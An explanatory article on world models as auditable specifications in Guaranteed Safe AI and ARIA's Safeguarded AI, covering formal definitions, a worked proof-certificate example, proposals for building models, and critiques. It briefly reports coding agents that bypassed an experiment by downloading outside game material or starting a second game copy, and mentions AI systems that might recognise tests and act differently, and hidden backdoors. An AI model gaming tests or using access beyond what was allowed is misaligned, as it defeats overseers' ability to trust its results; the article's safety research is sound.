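# World models as verifiable specifications in Guaranteed Safe AI and Safeguarded AI

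## What it means to verify an AI system against a world model

Guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) is a family of approaches to AI safety that aim to give quantitative proofs that an AI system will stay within agreed limits on harm. Such a proof requires a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world, and shows that the system is safe relative to that model. The name and general scheme come from a 2024 position paper. Since mid-2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, has supported similar work through its Safeguarded AI programme.

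### Two senses of "world model"

In most of machine learning, "world model" means something that a neural network has learned. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to continue games with legal moves without ever seeing a board or the rules. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced the model, researchers found a representation of the board inside the network using probes, small classifiers that try to read a given fact from a network's internal activity. When they edited that activity to match a different board, the predicted moves changed accordingly, which is better evidence than a correlation. Whether large language models have anything comparable for the world at large is still debated, according to Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024).

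Engineers also use the term "world model" for a network trained to predict the results of actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys the literature on these networks and warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy, because an error in observation, memory or evaluation can lead to an unsafe decision and then persist through later updates.

In GS AI, "world model" means a document, more like an engineer's load calculation than anything in a network's weights. People can read it, object to an assumption and change it. It is separate from the AI system being verified, which may or may not have an internal world model. The two meanings are confused often enough that Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, began by distinguishing them in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, after the host raised the question of whether today's AI systems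 have world models.

Some researchers want to combine learned and explicit world models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model while building a symbolic abstraction of it that a verifier can analyze. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists explicit models under the heading of world models with formal guarantees.

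### The case against relying on tests

Developers mostly establish the safety of their strongest models by testing. They ask the models questions, hire skilled people to attack them, and fix the problems they find. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that this approach cannot give a rigorous quantitative guarantee. David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", was then at ARIA, and Joar Skalse was at Oxford. Their fifteen co-authors include the machine-learning researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and specialists in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct.

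Their examples include ChatGPT, whose safeguards users got round within a day of its release despite months of evaluation, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour that an attacker could plant and make cryptographically hard to detect. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of the ARIA programme, adds that finding no problems with a finite list of questions is very weak evidence about prompts outside the list, although a test that does find a problem is good evidence of one. Users also wrap models in programs that call them repeatedly, and the number of such arrangements grows even faster than the number of prompts.

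Testing can produce numerical estimates of risk, as the 2024 paper acknowledges. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, though a car that failed at exactly that rate would still have about a 37% chance of covering the distance without a failure. But the estimate holds only while road conditions stay the same, and human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. The assumption of unchanged conditions is even less reliable for a capable AI system, which might recognise a test and behave differently in it, and whose deployment may create situations that no test contained.

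Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison seems right as a goal but is less convincing as a forecast, because engineers could measure how steel behaves under load, and nobody has an equivalent measurement for how a population responds to a persuasive chatbot.

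### The three components

A Guaranteed Safe (GS) AI system has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is an algorithm that proves how well the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model, or puts a bound on how well it does.

The need for the first component, the world model, is the least obvious. Without one, a verifier can only relate an AI system's inputs to its outputs. Some useful properties can be checked this way, such as adversarial robustness, which requires, for example, that a tiny change to a picture not change the label a classifier gives it. Physical safety also depends on what the outputs lead to in the world. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that accepts or rejects DNA sequences before anyone synthesises them. The sequence and the verdict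 alone don't determine whether the molecule could make somebody ill, because that depends on how molecular structure relates to disease. The world model has to describe this relation so that the verifier can check outcomes.

How much the model must contain varies widely. For an AI system that translates code from one language to another, the model may only need to state which inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do. For a self-driving car, it must cover other road users, the weather and the rest of the vehicle. The paper requires the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of allowing too many possibilities.

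The specification uses the vocabulary of the world model, so it can only forbid what the model can express. Harm is the obvious thing to forbid, and the paper's appendix on harm offers a starting definition: an event causes harm if it brings about an outcome worse than some default, and an alternative event would have brought about a better one. The result depends heavily on the default, which the modeller has to supply. The paper calls applying the definition in a complex model "to put it mildly, a challenge". It also proposes that collective deliberation, not the developer, should ideally set the acceptable level of risk.

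If the verifier can establish that an AI system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification, the guarantee holds even for a neural network whose internal workings no one understands.

### The formal definition

In the paper's formal version, S is the set of possible states of the world, A is the set of actions open to the AI system, and O is the set of observations it can receive. For any set X, Δ(X) is the set of all probability distributions over X, and P(X) is the set of all subsets of X. Π is the set of all policies, and M is the set of all world models.

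- A policy π: (O×A)\*×O → Δ(A) takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns probabilities for the next action. This is the AI system as the verifier sees it.
- A world model m: S×A → P(Δ(O×S)) takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what the system observes next and which state the world enters next.
- A safety specification ψ: Π×M → [0,1] gives every pair of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1, for instance the probability of an accident.
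- A verifier, Π×M → P([0,1]), is an algorithm that computes or estimates ψ(π,m). Its answer is a set of values, such as "somewhere between 0 and 0.02".

A GS AI system consists of these four things together, on condition that the verifier's answer lies within some permissible set.

The policy works from observations while the world model tracks states, so a specification can refer to facts that no sensor measures. The score is deliberately bounded so that a system has no reason to push further once it completely satisfies the specification, whereas an unbounded reward would always leave more to gain.

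The outer P in the world model's formula means that the model may return many distributions for each state and action, where an ordinary probabilistic model would return one. Such a set of distributions is called a credal set, and it is used when the evidence does not single out one distribution. Dalrymple's thesis distinguishes Bayesian uncertainty, to which a modeller can attach probabilities, from Knightian uncertainty, to which the modeller cannot, because some spaces of possibilities have no natural weighting. Human behaviour is a likely candidate for Knightian uncertainty, since the modeller can list the ways a person might act without claiming to know how often each occurs. A guarantee must hold for every distribution in the credal set, so a wide set makes the guarantee weak, but a narrow one may leave out the true distribution.

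### A worked example

Suppose an AI controller runs a machine whose danger level goes from 0 to 5. The process stops at level 0, where the machine has shut down safely, or at level 5, where there has been an accident. At any level in between, each step raises the danger by one with probability p and otherwise lowers it by one. The engineers do not know p, so they assume only that it lies between 0.2 and 0.3 under this controller in their world model. That interval gives the credal set, with one distribution for each allowed value of p. The machine starts at level 1, and the specification concerns the probability that it ever reaches level 5.

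Simulation would give an estimate for whichever values of p the engineers tried. A proof certificate covers all of them. It is a mathematical object that shows a property to hold and that is much easier to check than to find. Here it takes the form of a function V that assigns a number to each danger level:

V(i) = ((7/3)^i − 1) / ((7/3)^5 − 1)

The fraction 7/3 is the odds of a fall against a rise in the worst allowed case, 0.7 divided by 0.3. V is 0 at level 0 and 1 at level 5. The remaining check is that the expected value of V after the next step never exceeds its current value.

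| Danger level | V now | Expected V next, p = 0.2 | Expected V next, p = 0.3 | Expected V next, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0196 | 0.0130 | 0.0196 | 0.0261 |
| 2 | 0.0652 | 0.0500 | 0.0652 | 0.0804 |
| 3 | 0.1717 | 0.1362 | 0.1717 | 0.2072 |
| 4 | 0.4202 | 0.3374 | 0.4202 | 0.5030 |

At p = 0.2 the expected value falls, and at p = 0.3 it stays exactly level. For values in between there is nothing more to compute, because the expected value changes in a straight line with p. (The last column lies outside the model and comes in below.)

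The bound follows in two steps. Since the expected value never rises, the average of V over all possible futures, after any number of steps, is at most V(1). And since V is never negative and equals 1 in every future that has ended in an accident, that average is at least the probability of an accident so far. So the accident probability can never exceed

V(1) = (7/3 − 1) / ((7/3)^5 − 1) ≈ 0.0196,

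or about 2%. The argument holds even if p drifts from step to step, as long as it stays in the interval. It also shows what the credal set costs. A modeller who treated p as fixed and spread belief evenly over the interval would report a risk of about 0.9%. The 2% figure is higher because it has to survive the worst case.

Mathematicians call a function whose expected value never rises a supermartingale. In *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2023) give the general rule for models with a single known distribution, which is that the function must be non-negative, at least 1 wherever the bad event has happened, and never rising in expectation elsewhere. To find such a function when no textbook formula exists, they train a neural network as the certificate on a sample of states, then use a logic solver to check the conditions over every possible state.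 If the solver finds a state where a condition fails, they add that state to the sample and resume training. The training can be unreliable because only the check has to be right. On a set of benchmark programs, this method gave bounds at least as tight as those of an older symbolic method, and it worked on some models that the older method could not handle.

Certificates may be easier to find for policies trained with reinforcement learning, because the training often estimates a value function, the expected future reward from each state. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a suitable reward and under some conditions on the policy, a constant minus the value function is itself a certificate. Finding a certificate then only requires evaluating the policy and checking the result. The paper's experiments used small grid worlds,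 and its certificates establish that a property holds with probability one, so they do not provide a bound like the 2% above.

This division of labour is much of the appeal for ARIA. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann wants AI to do the difficult search while the checker stays small and trusted.

### What the proof leaves out

Suppose p is really 0.4. The accident probability from level 1 is then about 7.6%, nearly four times the bound. The proof is still valid, but it covers only machines with p between 0.2 and 0.3. The last column of the table shows that at p = 0.4 the expected value of V rises at every level, so a checker using a wider interval that included 0.4 would have rejected the certificate. But the checker uses the interval the engineers wrote down, and someone can discover that this interval is wrong only by watching the actual machine and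 counting how often the danger goes up.

A certificate therefore applies only to one combination of system, policy and specification, and a change in the system's behaviour can void it. *VeRecycle* (2025) is an attempt to recover the guarantees that still hold after a change. Omissions from the world model are harder to catch than wrong numbers. If the machine can injure a bystander at level 2, no value of p will reveal it, because the model has no state for that injury. The main dispute about GS AI is how far modellers can avoid both kinds of error outside toy examples.

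In the podcast, Ammann argues that every safety claim rests on assumptions, and that an explicit model at least lets others see and challenge them. The example partly supports this. An inspector can test the claim that "p is at most 0.3", whereas a clean record in trials would have depended on the same fact without anyone having written it down.

### How strong a verifier has to be

Verification comes in degrees, and the 2024 paper ranks verifiers by the guarantee they would give.

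| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that results are comparable across systems |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random, for wider coverage |
| 4 | Attacks the system automatically, seeing only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | Attacks it automatically, using its internal states as well |
| 6 | Searches in a way that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
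| 7 | Combines levels 5 and 6, for instance by looking first where trouble is likeliest |
| 8 | Does the same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite run |
| 9 | Gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Does the same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The authors think strong guarantees start at level 8. Their definition of GS AI is looser, since it also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computation, which are of little use to someone deciding when to deploy a system. The danger-level proof reaches level 10, but only because it is tiny. The authors consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people need not follow a proof if they can trust the program that checks it, and such a program can be a few hundred lines long. They acknowledged in 2024 that guarantees at these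 levels required a great deal of specialist labour even for simple properties of ordinary software, and they expected AI to take over much of it.

### Why model the world and not read the policy

Researchers could instead use interpretability tools, which are meant to show how a network computes its answers, to turn the policy into readable code and then prove things about that code directly. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this as a possible alternative but prefer their own approach because the world may be simpler than a policy that does well in it. For example, the rules of chess are much less complex than a policy that plays chess well, and the axioms of Euclidean geometry are far easier to write down than a program that is good at proving theorems from them.

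Both examples favour the authors' side, because the rules of chess and geometry are already stated exactly and cover everything in those domains. A hospital or a power market has no such rulebook, so a readable policy might be easier to produce there than a readable world model. Reading the policy would show what the system will do, but a claim about what happens to patients as a result would still need some model of the patients. The authors regard it as an empirical question, to be settled domain by domain, whether interpretable world models or interpretable policies are easier to produce.

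## How an auditable world model would be built

The danger-level machine needed a model with six states and one unknown number. A model of a hospital or a power grid would be far too large for a few engineers to write unaided, so GS AI proposals need to specify who or what would write the model and how people would check it.

### The Open Agency Architecture

davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022) gave the first full account of how to build an auditable world model. The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) separates jobs that today's large models do all at once. One part of the system learns a world model from scientific data, while people state which outcomes they want. Another part then searches for policies that do well according to the model. A policy acts in real time only after these steps. The precedent is MuZero, a program that learns a model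 of a game and plans with it. davidad thought MuZero could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go. It shows that the separation can work, but its designers did not try to make the learned model readable.

The plan rests on three hypotheses and a thesis about time:

- The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis holds that developers can train a purely descriptive model that covers enough of the world, accurately enough, to end the "acute risk period", in which somebody might build a catastrophic AI system. A group of people must also understand this model as well as scientists understand existing science.
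- The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis concerns the specification. It holds that some set of features of possible futures, all of them understandable to people, would make human survival very likely if every feature stayed near zero, and that available science can keep them there.
- The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis holds that a formally verified checker could bound a trained policy's performance relative to the model, soon enough for developers to want to switch to this method. AI heuristics may make the checker faster but cannot affect whether its answers are correct.
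- The Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis holds that developers can train a policy to care only about a fixed period, perhaps some decades, so that it does not lock in its influence for good.

In davidad's view, if any of these failed, the failure would be visible before deployment, and the project would fail without causing a catastrophe. That is plausible for model checking, where failure means that no proof is found. It is less convincing for Scientific Sufficiency, because reviewers can approve a model that lacks something none of them thought of.

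In March 2024 davidad marked the draft as largely outdated, in favour of the ARIA thesis, and stopped using OAA as a proper name. The draft's description of modelling is still useful because the later proposals face the same problem of keeping people in charge of a model too large for them to write.

### The modelling loop

In OAA, AI services called modellers take in real-world data and human ideas and propose pieces of a formal model. Some modellers search for trajectories (possible histories of the world) that the current model allows but that people would find very surprising. In a model of a river basin, for example, a search might find a history in which a reservoir empties overnight with every gate closed. Either the model lacks a rule about where water can go, or the reservoir really can leak that fast and the reviewers didn't know it. People decide which is true and accept or reject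 a change to the model. A version-control system, like those used for code, records every edit, who has reviewed it, which reviewers defer to which others, and where they have agreed to disagree.

The human part of the work would then resemble code review. As evidence that people can review formal text on this scale, davidad points to Google's codebase, where at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines. He also warns that reading a language model's explanation is no substitute for understanding the formal text, because such explanations are often untrue. But programmers can also find errors by running their code, since faulty code tends to fail soon after someone runs it. Reviewers of a world model would often lack that help, because a wrong assumption about an event such as a rare flood may go unnoticed for decades.

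The search for surprises is also better at finding what a model wrongly allows than what it wrongly leaves out. It would not catch the missing bystander in the danger-level example, because a reviewer would have to notice that somebody should have been hurt in a history where nothing eventful happens.

The Gaia Network, proposed in December 2023, is a decentralised and more incremental variant of OAA. Its designers thought OAA demanded too much formal work up front and would need new institutions. They proposed that farmers, companies and agencies run probabilistic models of whatever they know best, such as one plot of land, and connect these models through a shared protocol. Rival models of the same thing could coexist, and users would choose the one that predicted best for them. The designers tried part of this in a small pilot with land management software. Such a network could start with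 existing tools, but it gives up much of the formality a verifier needs, and a model's success at predicting everyday events is weak evidence that it can predict rare disasters.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world models by how much safety each would provide if developers built it successfully. Several levels of the ranking involve causal models, which describe what influences what and so can be used to predict the effects of an action.

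| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the implementation |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, which people can test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed |
| 3 | One or more causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited |
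| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

Neither level 0, the lowest, nor level 5, the highest, uses a world model. At level 0 the developers rely on assumptions that nobody has written down, while at level 5 they make none. If a proof shows that a program never sends a message longer than 280 characters, whatever anyone types into it, no discovery about its users can overturn that result. This is why level 5 ranks highest. But few important properties hold in every possible world, and rules about physical harm, such as the one for DNA screening, are not among them.

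Designers can mix levels of strictness within one system, for example by modeling the sensors strictly and the people nearby more loosely. The paper describes four main ways to obtain a model.

### Models written by engineers

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and scientists write them for epidemics and particle collisions. They turn known mechanisms and measurements into equations or a probabilistic program, which is code that can represent uncertain quantities and compute how likely different outcomes are.

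Dalrymple and colleagues think that this method gives the best understanding of a model's assumptions and where they stop applying. They place the result at level 4 or 5. That seems generous, because level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physics, and ordinary flight equations lack one. They also doubt that people could write sufficiently accurate models of human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem entirely by hand.

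### Programs written by language models

Language models could write most of the world model. Given a description in ordinary language, usually with a record of past events, they would produce a program that predicts what happens next. People can often read such programs because language models learn from code that people wrote. The 2024 paper rates such a model from level 2 to level 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it, and gives predictive accuracy as the likely main difficulty.

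Experiments since then have made progress in small worlds. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, tested a coding agent on 25 games from a benchmark in which players must discover the rules and the goal. The agent writes its theory of each game as a Python program, and a checker tests whether the program reproduces everything observed so far. As the agent carries out a plan, another program compares each predicted frame with the real one and stops at the first mismatch. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the agent completely solved 15 games and averaged 58.12% on a score based on how efficiently humans play. With the older GPT-5.4, it solved 8 and averaged 41.29%. In March 2026, frontier systems had scored below 1% on the benchmark.

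The checker can only compare a program's predictions with what has already happened. The first wrong prediction wastes a move in a game, but in a power station it could lead to an accident. Rodionov also found that agents in earlier, less secure set-ups sometimes bypassed the exercise. One appears to have downloaded outside material about its game, and another appears to have started a second copy of the game to try out moves. He closed these gaps and discarded the old results, but an AI modeller in a real project might have similar shortcuts available.

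Random events make the task harder. In *CASSANDRA*, Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write code for effects that are certain and to help find a graph of causes for those that are uncertain. They tested the method in a simulated coffee shop, where a planner used the resulting world model to set prices and manage stock for 50 days. The planner finished with an average budget of 9,951, compared with 4,853 when the world model treated the uncertain quantities as independent of one another and about 1,670 when the graph search ran without the language model's input on what was plausible. The full method found a link that the shop's description had not mentioned, from customer satisfaction to the number of customers on the same day. It also drew a false link between the stocks of coffee and milk. Anyone who reads the graph can see that mistake, which is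 an advantage over a neural network's weights, but it would be much harder to find among a hundred thousand links.

A model can also predict single steps well and still be a poor basis for planning. *Agent2World* (2025) used a benchmark of 18 simulated control environments, where different methods produced programs that predicted the next state with nearly the same accuracy (0.917 and 0.914 in one comparison). Yet a planner did better with *Agent2World*'s own programs, by 0.132 on a scale from random action to planning with the true environment. A likely reason is that a planner seeks out the states where the model predicts the highest reward, so errors there matter more than the average error. Newer language models still write code that runs but is wrong. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 were comparatively good at writing three-dimensional worlds that ran.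 Repairing the technical errors in models' programs made many more of them run but improved their structure and physics much less.

*Memento 3* (2026) pairs each program with a rulebook in ordinary language and checks both against the same evidence, which would give reviewers something easier to read than code. *One Life to Learn* (2025) writes the laws of a game with random events in Python, partly because language models handle Python much better than a specialised planning language. ARIA instead funds modelling languages designed for proofs. In an example from *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, a blocked corridor stops a delivery robot, and a language model rewrites both the specification and the program before a formal verifier checks them. An auditor would presumably want a person to approve the new specification.

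### A distribution over theories

Many different programs may fit the same data. Machine-learning systems often settle on one explanation and then make confident mistakes in new situations. Bayesian inference avoids this by giving every theory T a probability in the light of the data D:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T)

P(D | T) is the probability of the data if the theory is true, and P(T), the prior, is the theory's plausibility beforehand. The result, P(T | D), is the posterior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses a prior that falls exponentially with a theory's length. If every extra bit halves the prior, a theory ten bits longer than its rival has 1/1,024 of the rival's prior, and matches its posterior only if it makes the data 1,024 times as probable. Predictions average over all theories, weighted by their posteriors. If two equally probable theories remain, and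 a drug is deadly according to one and harmless according to the other, the predicted risk of death is 50%. A conventionally trained network might adopt only the theory that the drug is harmless.

Since nobody can list all theories, researchers have to approximate the posterior. They can train generative flow networks (GFlowNets), neural networks that produce candidate theories roughly in proportion to their posterior weights, or they can keep a population of candidate programs and reweight it as data arrive. More computation brings both methods closer to the true posterior. The 2024 paper places the result at level 2, or at level 4 if the theories pass further checks. According to the 2025 paper, researchers had tried these inference methods only on domain-specific theories short enough for networks far smaller than frontier models to generate.

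That paper sets out Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a system that explains and predicts without having goals. Its world model generates causal theories, and a separate "inference machine" uses them to answer questions. The game of Go shows why this separation might help. The rules fit on a page of code, and although playing well takes a large network, that network can train on games generated from the rules. Similarly, real data would be needed only to identify the theories, and the inference machine could train on examples generated from them. The short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing model into a guardrail that estimates the risk of another AI system's actions, while the long-term version requires training from scratch. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that most approaches of this kind depart significantly from the standard recipe for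 training the strongest models, or do not use neural networks at all.

Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, developed the design further in *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which describes a generator that proposes hypotheses and a neutral estimator that assigns them probabilities. Before training, a step called contextualization turns a sentence such as "the Earth is flat" into a record that a particular source made this claim. The system must then infer whether the claim is true. Much of the causal model stays implicit in the estimator, and the generator draws out "interpretable fragments" as questions require them. A full causal world model is still a goal.

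*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the mathematics. Each statement that is either true or false has its own variable. There are too many variables to list, so the causal model is a program that takes any variable and returns the equation that determines its value from its causes and random noise. A neural network, the Predictor, estimates posterior probabilities. For harder questions, an "Explainer" proposes intermediate statements whose probabilities are used to reach the answer, and people can inspect that chain of reasoning.

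Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. C is the most that training can multiply such a share. The paper argues that both are small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and training never rewards a prediction for its consequences. This argument is not part of the proof.

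This guarantee differs from the one in GS AI, which bounds the probability of an accident relative to a model that people can read in full. Bengio and colleagues measure safety relative to the posterior and leave open whether the data are enough for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards. The preference for short theories makes this gap serious. When the data contain no evidence of a hazard, a theory that includes it will usually be longer than one that omits it, and 20 extra bits reduce its weight to about a millionth of the shorter theory's. A worst-case guarantee over a credal set would give the hazard full weight, provided that somebody had thought to include it in the set.

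The design is also unfinished. Contextualization has a list of requirements but no complete algorithm, and the Predictor might encode beliefs that the Explainer cannot put into words. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the safety case as dependent on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee. Bengio argued in an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in April 2026, that the Predictor could also become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics reply that the approach may be less solid in practice and may arrive too late to matter.

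Scientist AI gives an auditor samples and explanations to examine, but no complete model to approve. *AI and World Models* (2026) suggests a variant closer to GS AI, an "Engineer AI" that would prove its designs safe relative to a world model. Non-AI methods would then check the proofs.

### Abstraction from physics

The most ambitious option is to derive the world model from the laws of physics and prove that the simplification omits no dangerous behavior. The proof would have to show that the model is a sound abstraction, meaning that it allows everything the detailed system can do. Each detailed state corresponds to one or more abstract states, and whenever the detailed system can move from one state to another, the abstract model must allow a matching move.

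An abstract model of a water tank that overflows at 100 cm might have four states: low (below 30 cm), middle (30 to 69), high (70 to 99) and overflow. If the level, in whole centimetres, changes by at most 5 cm a minute, the model must allow a move from middle to high, because a level of 69 can rise to 74, and from high to overflow, because 99 can rise to 100. It can rule out a direct move from middle to overflow. Any proof that this model supports also holds for the real tank, but the proofs may be weak. For example, starting from middle, the model allows an overflow in the second minute, while the real tank could not overflow before the seventh. Finer states would give a better bound but make the model larger.

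Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current physics is completely accurate in some domains, since effects such as quantum gravity appear irrelevant to today's AI systems. The specification would have to keep the system inside those domains. The main obstacle is the immense amount of computation needed to produce and verify such models. To reduce it, they suggest building the models in layers, as scientists describe a fluid in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms. One of the main disputes about GS AI is whether models based on physics can be extended to people and institutions.

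### How much the model must contain

Which of these methods is practical depends on the task. For code translation, an engineer could write down the input conditions and the attacker's abilities directly. An AI system that runs a data centre needs a model of the tenants, the allocation of resources and the secured hardware, all of which people designed.

For self-driving cars, the world model is expected to combine parts written by experts with parts learned from data. Onboard monitors would check during the journey whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system would take over, with a shorter list of safety rules and a model that assumes less about the surroundings.

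Systems that people built are usually easier to model, but an AI system that rewrites old software to remove its bugs first has to infer from the code what the software was meant to do.

At the other extreme, a diagnosis system needs a world model that describes human physiology, disease, and the outside factors that cause or worsen illness. The paper does not explain which method would produce such a model. Engineers could hardly write all of it by hand, and the strongest results for programs written by language models come from games and simulated businesses, where researchers can compare the model with the true rules.

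## Whether a guarantee about the model holds in the real world

A proof certificate establishes a conclusion about the world model. Whether that conclusion also holds for an actual power grid or laboratory depends on evidence that no verifier can supply, and most criticism of GS AI concerns this gap between model and reality. The main critics approve of formal verification but doubt that it can do what the 2024 paper requires.

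### The charge that the problem has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a randomised testing tool that about a million developers use, and works at Anthropic but speaks only personally on this subject. Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes substantial gaps between the properties people want, the specification that might ensure them, the program that implements it, and reality. On this view, a world model does not close the last gap, because somebody must still show that the model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer that person to do threat modelling directly, by listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't.

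Dalrymple and colleagues answer, as Ammann does in the podcast, that every safety strategy rests on assumptions and that a world model makes them explicit. They add that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a specification is met, presumably no other method can ensure it either.

GS AI and its rivals all depend on assumptions, but this doesn't answer the point about time. A threat model also puts assumptions in writing, usually with much less work, so making them explicit doesn't by itself justify a formal model. Formal verification also checks that the conclusion follows in every case the model allows, including cases nobody thought to list. This check is very useful for a system with millions of states and a few measurable assumptions, such as how fast a valve closes, but much less useful when the assumptions themselves are in doubt, because the formal modeller has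 no better evidence for them than the threat modeller.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that verification tools cannot handle networks with billions of parameters. Nora Ammann largely agrees in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), but considers this irrelevant because the verifier can check what a network proposes without examining the network itself.

### Complexity, measurement and people

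The most detailed written critique is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which a prover could derive what will happen. Even with such rules, a prover would need measurements of the starting conditions far more detailed than anyone can make. One of Dickson's examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no guarantee about the landing itself or about a defective transistor in the lander's computer.

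Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the known laws of physics are accurate in the range where today's AI systems operate. This is probably true, but by itself it does little to show that a guarantee holds in the real world. Engineers measure the friction in a bearing rather than calculate it from particle physics, and they use approximations that hold under particular conditions. A proof that began with fundamental laws would have to justify every approximation along the way. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, gives a more practical answer in a comment under Ammann's post, where he says that engineers design things so that they can model them. Chip designers, for instance, follow rules that give strong guarantees about how a chip behaves.

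In reply to the point about measurement, Ammann argues that only exact predictions need complete starting conditions. A model can be used to show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. That bound is imprecise but true, and a safety proof only needs it to be true. Ammann also cites a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was the hardest part to model, but adding three springs to the simulation represented it well enough for the robot to beat most people. As Ammann acknowledges, nobody has a certified limit on the error of that approximation. The example therefore shows that a simple model can be useful, which is weaker than showing that it is sound.

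The disagreement is clearest in DNA screening. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving a sequence safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and Dickson thinks that predicting a virus's effects would require a simulation of the whole body. Ammann proposes a narrower test. A modeller would work out whether any pairing of a protein that the virus codes for with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. If none can, the virus cannot infect anyone, whatever the rest of the body does. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, and it covers only part of the specification in the 2024 paper, which mentions toxic chemicals as well as pathogens.

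Omohundro's version needs no biology in the proof. A biosafety board lists the permitted sequences, and the proof shows only that the machine rejects all others. The world model then describes a machine that people designed, and the board makes the hard biological judgement. This restriction burdens researchers who want to make something new.

People are harder to model than machines. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest describing each person by a set of possible behaviours and having the verifier check the specification for each one. For a car approaching a crossing, the set might include a pedestrian waiting, walking or running, and the car meets the specification if it can stop in time in all three cases.

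Modelling people with a set of possible actions works well when physics limits what they can do in the next few seconds. For an AI system that talks to people over months, the set would have to contain almost anything a person might do after a conversation. A commenter under Ammann's post asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and the post largely concedes the difficulty. Ammann considers GS AI a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Electrical grids and supply chains are better candidates because individual actions there tend to average out, but this is a statistical assumption. A strict worst-case model allows everyone in the country to switch on the kettle at the same moment, and the modeller can exclude that only by making a claim about how often people do things.

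Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the complexity objection by pointing to the most worrying scenarios, in which an AI system reliably carries out complicated plans. If the world is predictable enough for such plans to succeed, they argue, it is predictable enough to model. This inference is weaker than it looks, because the AI system needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the verifier accepts. The system's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network that nobody can read, which doesn't help people who need a document they can audit.

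### Loose enough to be true, tight enough to be useful

A world model that allows anything to happen is sound, but no useful policy can pass verification against it. Modellers have to rule out enough possibilities for a useful policy to pass, without ruling out anything that could actually happen.

For the danger-level machine, the 2% bound came from assuming that p, the probability of a rise, is at most 0.3. Other limits give these results:

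| Highest p the model allows | Bound on the accident probability |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 2.0% |
| 0.4 | 7.6% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 38% |
| 1.0 | 100% |

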